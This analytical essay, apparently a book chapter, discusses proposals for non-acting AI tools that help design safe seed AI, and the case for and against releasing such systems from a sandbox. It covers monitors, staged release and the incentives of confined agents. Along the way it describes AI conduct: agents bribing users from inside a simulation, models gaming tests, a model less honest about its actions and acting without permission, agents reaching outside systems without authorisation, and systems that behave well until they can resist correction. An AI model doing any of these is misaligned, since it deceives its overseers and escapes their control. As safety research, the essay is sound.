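In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard proposed a more modest use for the first system. Designers propose an agent with a utility function, and the decision-support system simulates it inside the learnt model up to a chosen date. The model is partly random, so the system runs the simulation many times. The designers can then explore the results much as they would in Google Earth, moving around the simulated world and backwards and forwards in time. They can also calculate figures such as people's future wealth and health.

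These simulations show the future that the candidate agent expects its choices to bring about, so they do not have to be accurate forecasts. If that future has no people in it, the designers can reject the utility function without knowing whether the agent would have succeeded. The method is much worse at finding mistaken beliefs, because the agent and the simulation use the same model. If the model wrongly treats a chemical as harmless, the agent will spread it and the simulated people will stay healthy.

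A candidate agent might work out that it is in a simulation. Hibbard imagined it trying to bribe the users, perhaps through a message written in the simulated world, by offering to work for them in reality if they altered the simulation in its favour. He therefore defined its utility function over the simulated world only, set utility to zero after the end date, and allowed nobody to look at a run until it had finished. The agent would then have nothing left to gain by the time anyone read its offer. He did not claim that these measures solved the problem.

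The end date distorts what the designers see. An agent whose utility stops in year 50 has no reason to leave a forest standing for year 51, so in the simulation it may fell every tree in the last few years. Hibbard proposes running the simulation well past the period of interest. If each year counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, an event 30 years later has about 4 per cent of the weight, so designers who cared about the first 50 years could simulate 80 and ignore the last 30.

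Hibbard thought the greatest risk came from the users. They would have a working agent and a detailed preview of what it could do for them, and might be tempted to connect it to the real world.

### What people would want after reflection

Hibbard's simulated people rate the future with the opinions they have at launch. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a goal that depends less heavily on those opinions. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, a person decides to take box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The person's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

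An initial AI would study people, work out how their wishes would develop on reflection, and act where those wishes agreed. If people would then want a different AI, the initial AI would build it. For example, if nearly everyone would want cures for painful diseases but people would remain evenly divided over how to educate children, the AI would work on the cures and leave education alone.

This goal could correct moral mistakes that most people make today, which Hibbard's launch-day ratings would preserve. But it is much harder to check, because a real customer can't tell designers what he would think after centuries of study, though he can tell them whether his simulated double has rated a future correctly. What he would think may also depend on the order in which he learns things, so designers would have to choose an order or a way of averaging over many. Yudkowsky's initial AI also acts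 on its own conclusions, so people could reject them only if the designers added a separate step for this.

In a plan posted on an internet forum in 2016, people do more of the work. They build a tool AI and use it to improve itself, as a programmer might use a text editor to edit the editor's own code. They have it build a very detailed model of the world, including what it means for an AI to be friendly. They also have it build software for browsing the model and explaining its contents. When they find the part of the model that corresponds to universal flourishing, they tell the tool to turn itself into an agent and work towards that.

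The plan assumes that a machine can understand human values without sharing them, just as people know that evolution selected them for having descendants but use contraception anyway. A very capable AI would probably contain a good model of human values, so the designers would only have to define its goal in terms of that model.

Pointing to the right concept is hard because a model learnt from human writing might contain one concept for flourishing and another for whatever people describe as flourishing. Like the two explanations of the reward in Cohen and his colleagues' magic box, the two concepts would agree in nearly every example the designers looked at. They would stop agreeing once a powerful agent started looking for the easiest way to produce one of them.

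One suggestion in the plan was to build several models of human values by different methods and stop for review whenever any of them classed an action as bad. If five models each missed 20 per cent of bad actions, and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss only 0.03 per cent. But if the models all missed the same 10 per cent because they had learnt from the same books, adding more models trained on those books would not bring the figure below 10 per cent.

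Another forum user worried that the tool might kill people while building its model, if their atoms would help improve the model. The reply was that a tool follows a definite procedure, as a search engine does, and does not look for every possible way to improve its results. A third contribution showed how the procedure itself could go wrong. A search engine that ranks pages by predicted user satisfaction will sometimes choose a comfortable falsehood over an unpleasant truth. If it predicts well enough, it will do this only when the user cannot find out, so every answer the user checks will be correct.

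### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a modern version of the non-acting system, called Scientist AI. The paper suggests using Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build superintelligent AI more safely. It describes the last of these as particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author and a prominent deep learning researcher, founded the nonprofit LawZero to pursue the idea.

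Scientist AI consists of a world model, which proposes theories that explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine, which uses all the theories to answer questions of the form "how probable is *Y*, given *X*?" Suppose people ask how likely a design is to cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.7, the risk is 2 per cent. Under another, which has a probability of 0.3, it is 40 per cent. The answer is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.134, or about 13 per cent. Hibbard's first system keeps only the most probable model, so it would lead people to expect a risk of 2 per cent.

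Scientist AI is also meant to separate what is true from what people write. When a sentence appears in its data, it learns that somebody wrote it, and treats the sentence's truth as one possible cause among others, such as the writer's wish to deceive. A value learner similarly treats the word "friendly" as a clue to something it cannot see. Scientist AI applies this method to goals when it checks another system's actions. It considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule, and rejects an action that is too likely to break the rule under any one of them.

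Most of the design is meant to keep the system from having goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that agency depends on intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They want a system with as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with current assistants, which developers train to please. That training makes a model sensitive to the effects of its own answers, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals.

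A predictor can still influence events if people act on its predictions. Suppose a laboratory asks the system which of two designs it will have adopted in a year, and always follows the forecast. Either answer would come true, so accuracy alone would not determine which one the system gave. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking what would happen if somebody deleted the answer before anyone read it, which leaves only one correct prediction.

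Questions about things that cannot happen cause a different problem. The probability of *Y* given *X* is *P*(*X* and *Y*)/*P*(*X*), which has no value when *P*(*X*) is zero. The system could then give any answer without being wrong, and a hidden goal could influence which one it gave. Bengio and his colleagues would reject such questions, and those with extremely improbable premises. This could hinder the design of a seed AI, because any particular long program that nobody has written is extremely improbable. The system's causal models may help, since they are designed to answer hypothetical questions, but the developers would have to decide carefully which questions to reject.

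They also argue that theories with hidden goals will have low probabilities, because a goal takes extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio added that predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors. On its own, this is weak evidence that training will avoid them. Accurate predictors are also an exponentially small fraction, and training finds them because it rewards accuracy.

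A better argument concerns what training rewards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for the predictor in July 2026. To do serious harm through its answers, a predictor would have to coordinate them over many questions. Such coordination is rare when training begins, and training does not directly reward it. The safety case is a mathematical framework and does not measure how a large trained system behaves. It also depends on developers keeping other rewards out. If they selected versions of the predictor by how much customers liked them, they would reward the influence that the design is meant to exclude.

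The main practical criticism is that people want agents. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio accepted that people are demanding and building agents with goals, and said he could have explained better how a predictor would help. In the short term, he would use it to monitor agents that nobody trusts. Suppose a laboratory blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. If the predictor estimates 0.5 per cent but the true figure could be from 0.1 to 3 per cent, a cautious monitor should block the action. The monitor has to be at least as capable as the agent it is watching, so a predictor that can supervise a seed AI at first may not be able to do so for long.

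Bengio and his colleagues also suggest that, if people do build general agents, a Scientist AI converted into an agent and checked by its own safeguards would be a good place to start. This is close to the last step of the 2016 plan.

### What the proposals have in common

The proposals differ a good deal in detail, but the case for using a tool of this kind rests on four premises:

1. A system that does not act can be capable enough to help design a seed AI.
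2. The system's answers do not serve goals of its own.
3. People can tell a safe design from an unsafe one with the system's help.
4. The system is easier to make safe than the seed AI.

The premises do not have to be certain. If the four were independent and each had a probability of 0.8, the probability that all of them hold would be about 0.41. That would be much better than writing a seed AI directly with a 10 per cent chance of success. But the comparison leaves out how the plan might fail. A tool that is too weak would waste time, but one with hidden goals could lead people to build something worse than they would have built without it.

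The premise about capability is plausible for part of the work. To be useful, a tool has to find things about AI design that people have missed, and a system with that much understanding would be dangerous if it had goals. But it would not need every dangerous skill, since predicting how a design will behave does not require practice at persuading people or breaking into computers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a predictor could also help with experiments. The predictor would propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, people would carry them out, and the results would go into the data for the next round. This would recover some of the advantage that Gwern thought agents had in choosing what to learn, though the speed would still depend on people.

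The premise about hidden goals is strongly supported for Hibbard's ideal procedure, but much less so for a trained network. Developers could test a network on questions whose answers they know, including some where a system with a particular goal would gain by lying. But a network that recognised the test questions could answer them honestly and lie about others.

### Whether people can check a design

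Suppose that 10 per cent of the designs a tool produces are safe, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the safe designs and 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 are safe, and reviewers approve 90 of these. They also approve 45 of the 900 unsafe designs. The probability that an approved design is safe is therefore 90/135, or 67 per cent.

Now suppose that the designs are persuasive enough for half of the unsafe ones to pass. The reviewers approve 450 unsafe designs along with the 90 safe ones, so an approved design is safe only 17 per cent of the time. The reviewers are as good as before at recognising safe designs, and they approve far more designs, so they may feel that the project is going well. The result also depends on how good the tool is to begin with:

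| Share of designs that are safe | Share of unsafe designs that pass | Chance that an approved design is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 96% |
| 60% | 50% | 73% |

A tool can produce persuasive designs without any intention to deceive. If developers discard the designs that reviewers reject and train the tool on the ones they approve, the tool learns to produce whatever reviewers approve. Some of the rise in the approval rate will come from safer designs and some from designs whose faults are harder to see, and developers cannot tell from the rate alone how much comes from each.

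A second review helps a lot if the second group of reviewers makes different mistakes. In the original example, 81 safe designs and about 2 unsafe ones would pass both reviews, so 97 per cent of approved designs would be safe. If the second group misses exactly the same faults as the first and rejects only safe designs, the extra review makes an approved design slightly less likely to be safe.

The 2016 plan includes an argument that checking would be feasible. Either intelligence depends on a few important insights, in which case the program for a seed AI will be short enough for people to examine, or it depends on getting many small things right, in which case progress will be slow and people will have time to check. But a short program can still be hard to understand. AIXI's definition fits on one line, yet more than a decade passed before Leike and Hutter showed how little its Pareto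 optimality meant. Many small improvements could also come quickly if machines were making them.

Mathematical proof would be a better check where it is available, because a simple program can verify each step of a proof, however persuasive its author is. Under the 2016 plan, the tool would supply a proof with every improvement to its own code. Proof could reduce the share of unsafe designs that pass to nearly zero, but only for faults that somebody has defined. A proof that a design maximises a certain utility function does not show whether people should want that function maximised. Reviewers would still have to judge that, perhaps by looking at the futures in Hibbard's simulations.

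### The regress objection

A superintelligence could probably work out how to write a safe seed AI, but people have to write the seed AI before any superintelligence exists to help them. They cannot avoid this problem by telling the machine to become friendly once it can understand the word, because they would have to write that instruction as a program, with some criterion for what counts as friendly. If the criterion is slightly wrong, the machine may eventually understand the mistake better than its designers do and still have no reason to correct it.

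The objection defeats any plan to build a superintelligence first and ask it about safety afterwards. It is less damaging to a plan whose first system is safe for reasons people already understand, such as having a closed history or no step that takes actions. The regress ends if people can build one such system without help. Value learning also makes the first task smaller, because designers need only a rule for learning values, though they still have to find that rule.

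The first system is easier to make safe in some ways. It does not have to keep its goals stable while rewriting itself, and if it has no goals, it has no reason to resist being switched off. People can also run it, study the output and start again. But it has to model people accurately and describe what it has found in terms they understand. Yudkowsky expected this to be most of the work of building a safe agent, so building the first system may save less work than it seems to.

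The tool's help can also compound errors. Suppose it makes 100 changes to its own code, and each has a 99 per cent chance of leaving it as safe as before. The chance that all 100 do so is about 37 per cent, rising to about 90 per cent if the chance for each change is 99.9 per cent. Errors that reduce the tool's ability are easier to find because they lower its test scores. An error that shifts its estimate of what people value may leave those scores unchanged, and the altered tool then helps to judge the next change. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

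### How laboratories use AI for research

Leading laboratories have taken a different route. The models that help with AI research in 2026 can act, and their training relies heavily on reward. People decide what to work on and use the models mostly as assistants. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models now improve is good evidence that AI can speed up the design of its successors before anyone has built a full seed AI. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because faster improvement shows only that the new models are more capable.

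The way these models game their scores matters more when they do research. A model that exploits bugs in a laboratory's tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's, could report a successful new training method when it had only found a fault in the evaluation. Researchers would often discover this when the method failed to produce a better model. A method meant to make models more honest is harder to check, because a model that had learnt to hide its lies might pass the same tests as an honest one.

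Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, defend a version of this practice in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to aim for AI that does research with people instead of AI that improves itself alone. People and models would work together to choose problems, design experiments, analyse errors and develop the models' values. Developers would create tests of how well a model collaborates and train it to do better on them, as they already do for programming. People would then have a chance to change direction at every stage.

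Weston and Foerster expect this to be both faster and safer than full automation, though their position paper reports no experiments. The claim about speed is reasonable while models still lack abilities that human researchers have, but they also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once it does, waiting for people will slow the research down, as in Gwern's argument, and a laboratory in a hurry will have less reason to keep them involved. Weston and Foerster also leave open what the collaborating model should aim at. A model trained to score well on tests of collaboration could learn to make its human colleagues feel in charge, whether or not they were.

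Scientist AI could be used as a monitor in this process before anyone has built the full version. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes, in the short term, adapting an existing language model to estimate the risk of each action and explain its estimate. Such a monitor would be practical to build, but the underlying model would have learnt to imitate people, so the arguments about closed data and the absence of goals would not fully apply to it. A laboratory that used the monitor to review designs for a seed AI would also need to know how many unsafe designs it let through, which is hard to measure without some other way of recognising them.

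## Whether such a system should act outside a sandbox

A value learner that has helped to design a seed AI will know a lot about what people want, and its developers may wonder why it should only give advice. Releasing it means letting it act on the world without a person carrying out each action. People can still exchange messages with a confined system, test it and use its answers.

### Reasons for release

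A value learner may learn what people want better by interacting with them than by studying records. Suppose the sandwich drone has only a record of past orders, in which customers chose delivery to work or home. The record cannot show who would have preferred the park, because nobody was offered it. A drone that makes deliveries can offer the park and see who accepts. Records also go out of date. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* predicts that an advanced AI would probably reduce poverty and improve education, which would change people's values, so no record made before its release could contain the values people would hold afterwards.

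This is a better argument for letting the system interact with people than for letting it act, because a confined system can still learn from conversations that an operator passes on. It would mainly miss how people react to results they have experienced. For example, a customer may like the idea of lunch in the park until it rains. Acting also gives a system more ways to influence the evidence it learns from.

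Learning from everyone's daily life also means watching everyone, so Hibbard considered two ways of opting out. People could refuse to talk to the system's surrogate agents, but the system would still observe them and take their values into account. They could also ask the system to leave them out entirely, but then only other people's compassion would protect them.

Another argument against confinement is that it would remove most of the system's benefit. Hibbard wrote that in about 20 years he might be unable to drive and need nursing care, and a car or robot carer that only displayed advice would be little help to him. Confinement would limit research less, since the system could still supply a proof or a drug design.

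An AI's advice becomes less useful as it becomes harder to understand. Hibbard imagined the head of a company whose AI has built a model of society from everyone's conversations with their electronic companions. The model is too complex for anyone to explain to him, so he cannot make the decisions himself and instead tells the AI to maximise profits. People may be most tempted to release a system when they no longer understand it, which is also when they are least able to tell whether its goal is right.

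The last argument is that somebody else may release a less careful system first. In an online debate about testing AI in simulated worlds, a critic asked what one company would gain from its sandbox if a rival built a system without one a year later. The proposer replied that if the careful company succeeded first, it could release a system that had passed its tests and would quickly pull further ahead. This assumes that the careful company can finish first despite the time it spends on tests. Its system would also have to make the rival's harmless somehow, and giving it that job would mean trusting it with enormous power.

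### How much confidence release requires

The main argument against release is that people might never be able to undo the effects of an error in the learned values. Suppose that confined use is worth 10, and that release is worth 100 if the system's values are right and −10,000 if they are wrong. If *p* is the probability that they are right, release is better when

100*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*) > 10, or *p* > 10,010/10,100 ≈ 0.991

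The developers therefore need to be more than 99.1 per cent confident.

Suppose they start with even odds and run a test that a system with the right values always passes. If a faulty system passes with probability *f*, then a pass raises their confidence to

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*f*) = 1/(1 + *f*)

The developers' confidence after the system passes is high enough to justify release only if *f*, the share of faulty systems that pass, is below about 0.9 per cent. Passing a test that catches 95 per cent of faulty systems would raise their confidence only to about 95 per cent, and release would then be worth about −380. If they had been 90 per cent confident beforehand, this test would be good enough, because *f* could then be as high as 8 per cent.

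The answer depends heavily on how bad the developers think a mistake would be:

| Value of release if the values are wrong | Confidence needed | Highest pass rate for faulty systems, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 55% | 82% |
| −1,000 | 91.8% | 8.9% |
| −10,000 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| −1,000,000 | 99.991% | 0.009% |

Two developers could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about release, because they assign different values to the outcomes. Someone who thinks people could correct almost any mistake would choose a figure near the top of the table, and might release a system that was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while someone who fears human extinction would choose a figure near the bottom, where ordinary testing can't provide enough confidence. The required confidence also depends on the other values. If a successful release were worth 1,000, the developers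 would need only 91 per cent confidence. If people could carry out most of the system's advice themselves, so that confined use was worth 60, they would need 99.6 per cent.

People could also disagree about whose values count. Hibbard's formula for combining people's ratings can give everyone equal weight, but he pointed out that a company could weight people by how many shares they own. A system that had learnt the shareholders' values perfectly might have a value of 100 to them and a large negative value to everyone else.

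A supporter of release can reply that delay also does irreversible harm, since people will die of diseases the system might have cured. The example counts this as part of the difference between 10 and 100. But a delay usually loses only a little of the benefit, and it gives developers time to learn more. Suppose they are already 99.5 per cent confident, so that release is worth 99.5 − 50 = 49.5. If another year of tests would reduce the benefit by 1 and catch half the remaining faulty systems, waiting would be worth about 73.5. They should wait, even though they are confident enough to prefer release to permanent confinement.

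Another reply is that an uncertain system would let people correct its mistakes, as in the off-switch game. This helps only if the system is still uncertain when people discover the mistake.

A rival changes the calculation much more. Suppose the first system released will prevent any other, and a rival is sure to release one if the developers wait. If the rival's system has an even chance of having the right values, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,950, so the developers should release their own system if it is more likely than not to have the right values. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the rival will release its system, the developers need to be about 94 per cent confident that theirs has the right values.

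The rival can use the same argument. If each developer thinks its own system is 60 per cent likely to be right and the other's only 50 per cent, each will want to release first. By its own estimate, releasing first is worth 60 − 4,000 = −3,940, while an agreement to keep both systems confined would be worth 10. Competition is therefore a strong reason to look for such an agreement, and it justifies an early release only if no agreement is possible and the release would stop the rival.

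### Whether a tested agent will behave the same outside

Hibbard thought developers should test an advanced AI even if they had a proof that it was safe. Chip makers test their processors as well as proving them correct, and an advanced AI would be far more complex than a processor. Any proof about the AI's effects would also depend on a model of the world, which is only approximate because the system has limited observations and computing power. He therefore wanted the estimated errors to be small before the agent acted.

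He also admitted that his own proposal combined eight measures and was likely to contain errors. If each measure had a 99 per cent chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be only a 92 per cent chance that all eight would work. Each measure would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of working to raise the overall chance to 99.1 per cent.

The testing chapter of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* discusses whether a tested agent will act in the real world. Hibbard warned against thinking of the agent as a prisoner, because its utility function refers only to simulated events. A person trapped in a simulation would want to get out because the things people care about are outside. The agent would have no such reason, just as people who learn about a simulated world do not long to escape into it. The agent might try to bribe people into changing the simulation, but it would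 not behave well just to be released.

This argument is good for an agent whose goal the designers wrote, but weaker for a trained system, which may have acquired a goal that nobody wrote and that concerns the real world. The designers also have to change the agent before releasing it, because a utility function that scores only simulated events can't guide its actions in the real world. Once its utility function refers to real events, the agent has the motive it lacked during the test. The test can still show which kinds of future the designers' values would favour, but much less about how the released agent would treat its supervisors.

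The testers might still be tempted to let the agent out of the sandbox. Hibbard compared this risk to that of nuclear weapons, where people may be the weakest part of the safety system, and thought the best defence was to publish the test results.

The online debate about simulated worlds was partly about what happens after the tests. The proposer wanted to raise AI systems in worlds like those of advanced computer games, with magic in place of technology, without the systems knowing that they were in a simulation or that humans existed. The proposer imagined a planet so crowded that people could test nuclear weapons only on inhabited cities or in computers, and thought that only testing in computers was sane. The AI tests would begin with simple kindness. In the hardest ones, an agent that had gained absolute power over its world would have to decide whether to sacrifice itself to bring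 the other agents back to life.

The critic strongly favoured such tests but did not think they were enough. The code is only a procedure for learning, so different experiences can produce different agents. Code that produced a well-behaved agent in a simulation might produce a dangerous one when run with access to the real world. If developers train a new agent in the real world so that it can learn about people, they are using an agent that nobody has tested. They could instead release the agent they trained and tested in the simulation, but it knows nothing about people.

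The proposer answered that the developers could use a wide range of worlds and teach the agents to learn and serve the values of whatever other agents they met. This skill would depend on general principles, so it would not require accurate simulated physics the way a weapon would. The critic doubted that the principles were so simple. An animatronic robot can easily seem to have purposes of its own, but an AI would be wrong to work to give such robots more power over their surroundings. The proposer thought that people's sympathy for animals and imaginary beings comes from a very general mechanism of this kind. That may be true, but it suggests that the mechanism often picks out the wrong things.

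More varied tests will catch more faults, but not those that appear only outside the sandbox. Suppose 2 per cent of faulty systems would behave well in every simulated world and go wrong in the real one. At least 2 per cent of faulty systems will then pass, however many worlds the developers build. If the developers start from even odds that a system is faulty, these tests can never raise their confidence that it is sound above 1/1.02, or about 98 per cent, which is too low for release in the main example. To justify release, they would need some other kind of evidence, such as a good understanding of how the system makes its choices.

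### Designs that leave the sandbox

A sandbox does not stop a system from affecting the world if people use its answers. When a value learner designs a seed AI, affecting the world is the whole purpose, and a bad design could do as much harm as releasing the value learner. People therefore need to be as confident before switching on the seed AI as they would before releasing an equally powerful system.

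Confining the designer lets people check each design before they build it, and the design stays the same while they study it. A released agent could react to an investigation by hiding evidence or moving faster. Developers might also have good independent evidence for a design, such as a proof of the property they care about most, while having much less confidence in the system that produced it. Confinement is much more useful when such evidence is available than when people have to take the design on trust.

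### Removing the incentive to affect the outside world

A confined system might still choose its answers to bring about something outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, showed that designers can remove this incentive from a reward maximiser, at least in theory. Their agent, BoMAI, works in episodes of *m* steps. In each episode it maximises only the expected value of

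*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ

where the rewards are those of the current episode. The set-up is meant to ensure that its actions cannot affect the outside world until the episode is over. By then all the rewards it cares about are fixed, so it has nothing to gain from any outside event.

Suppose each episode has 10 steps, and honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step. The agent could instead spend 3 steps, without reward, persuading its operator to do something that would bring a reward of 1 at every step of all later episodes. With 100 steps left, AIXI would choose persuasion because its expected total would be 94.2 (4.2 from honest work in the episode's other 7 steps, plus 90 from later episodes), compared with 60 from honest work alone. BoMAI would keep working because it counts only the current episode's reward, which would be 6 with honest work and 4.2 with persuasion.

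BoMAI can also learn from live interaction while confined. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions. The probability that the mentor takes over depends on how much the agent expects to learn, and falls to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Their proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. This is similar to assuming that a value learner's candidate utility functions include the right one.

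*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result, notes that BoMAI also has to believe that outside events cannot affect its current reward. The agent might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. If nobody has ever changed that number, the agent's experience fits this hypothesis and the intended one equally well, as in the magic box example.

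The designers deal with this by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory. If a hypothesis needs *ℓ* units of memory to predict what happens within an episode, its prior weight is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the reward must also track those events, so it should need more memory. Needing 3 extra units divides its prior weight by 8 when *β* is 0.5, and by a million when *β* is 0.01.

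Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call a hypothesis benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Their theorem is

lim{*β*→0} *P*(after some episode, the agent always plans with a benign hypothesis) = 1

Designers can make this outcome as probable as they like by choosing a severe enough penalty. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.

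The assumption about memory is the hardest to check. In a public ranking of reinforcement learning agents, those that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. The paper offers this only as a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence because it mostly concerns the size of programs that engineers chose to write.

The theorem also does not specify how long the agent takes to become safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. Long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it should learn that its reward stops when an episode ends. This is plausible because the fact is simple and the mentor can demonstrate it. A severe penalty may also slow learning, since it lowers the weight of the true hypothesis compared with simpler false ones. Like AIXI, the agent would need far too much computation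 to run.

BoMAI still has an incentive to give answers that convince its operator, whether or not they are correct. The paper does not treat this as dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer, learn from it and try again. They could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal, and get better at judging its answers over time. This works for a faulty proof, or for a drug that still has to go through trials, but not for a seed AI if people discover the fault only after switching it on.

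The agent could also threaten to cause harm outside the sandbox unless the operator gave it a high reward. But it could affect the outside world only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by taking no action there afterwards.

The result for a reward maximiser does not carry over directly to a value learner. A value learner that wants its customer to get lunch cares about something outside the sandbox, however short its episodes are, so unlike BoMAI it has an incentive to affect the outside world. For confined work, an agent with a very limited goal could be safer than one that has learnt most of what people value. But if people let BoMAI act outside the sandbox during an episode, outside events could affect its current reward, and it would have a reason to control them.

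### Options between confinement and full release

Developers do not have to choose between a sealed sandbox and unlimited access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that it has many types and degrees. Four of the options are:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
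| Answers only | People decide whether to act | They may be unable to judge the answer |
| Narrow tasks | A mistake affects only part of the world | The system's abilities may extend far beyond its task |
| Reversible actions | People can undo mistakes and learn from them | Some actions only look reversible |
| Staged release | Each stage provides evidence before the next | Some faults appear only with wide access |

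Having the system only answer questions is the natural place to start, and when the answer is a proof or a computer program, this may provide most of the benefit. Hibbard's tests are stricter because the agent cannot talk to people at all. This removes many chances to persuade them, but also prevents them from asking the agent to explain its choices.

A narrow task limits the damage a system can do only if the system stays within that task. A general-purpose system that is told to deliver sandwiches and has access to the internet has many more ways to do harm than a drone that can only fly sandwiches around one town.

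Restricting a system to reversible actions can greatly lower the confidence developers need in its values. Suppose such a system is worth 40 if its values are right and −50 if they are wrong and people have to undo its work. If confined use is worth 10, letting the system act outside the sandbox is better when developers are more than 67 per cent confident that its values are right. Now suppose that in 1 per cent of cases where its values are wrong, the system takes an irreversible action that causes a loss of 10,000. The average outcome when its values are wrong falls to about −150, and developers need 84 per cent confidence. These rare irreversible mistakes account for two thirds of the expected loss, so it is very important to classify actions correctly as reversible or irreversible.

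Keeping a system's actions reversible can be difficult. If the system publishes a secret, nobody can make people forget it. Many small reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. People could easily switch off a food delivery system in its first week, but after ten years the town might have no other way to distribute food.

Staged release helps most with faults that become visible gradually. A trial with 1,000 customers will almost certainly reveal that a system treats 1 in 100 badly. But if a system behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, every early stage will go well and make the developers more confident. Developers can partly allow for this by deciding in advance what evidence each stage could provide, and by not treating a long record of good behaviour with little power as evidence of how the system would behave with a lot.

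A value learner could sensibly start by only answering questions, then take reversible actions in a narrow area, and get wider access only when people have independent evidence about its values. That way it could learn from live interaction without full release, which considerably weakens the first argument for release.

### What laboratories required in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI responded by requiring more evidence before training its models as well as before releasing them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs, checked its safeguards and looked for more evidence that the models act as people intend (alignment).

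On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration, since it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

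According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require another team member to write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to publish what it found. The dissent helps protect against a persuasive but faulty argument, but its author and the leaders who can veto the run all work for the company that wants to train the model.

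In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it carried out tasks without asking for permission. This is good evidence that tests can find such faults and that a company will sometimes cancel a release because of them. It does not show how many faulty models would pass the same tests, which developers would need to know to calculate their confidence.

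By November, OpenAI had adopted a form of staged release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a sandbox, practical use by employees, and release outside the company. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and alignment becomes more important as access widens. The company also concluded from the year's incidents that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. A system's values therefore matter even during research in a sandbox.

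On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may surpass people and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

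OpenAI's reason for the limits is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, which would be an argument against releasing it. A supporter of value learning could answer that a system that had learnt people's values correctly would let them stay in control if they wanted to. But people would still have to find out whether it had learnt their values correctly, and they could not rely on understanding the system to do so.

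The proposal also addresses competition between developers. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and said that this hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks, though it said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Shared standards would let a careful developer wait without falling behind, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce them. Unless developers can check that their rivals are also waiting, each still has a reason to release first.
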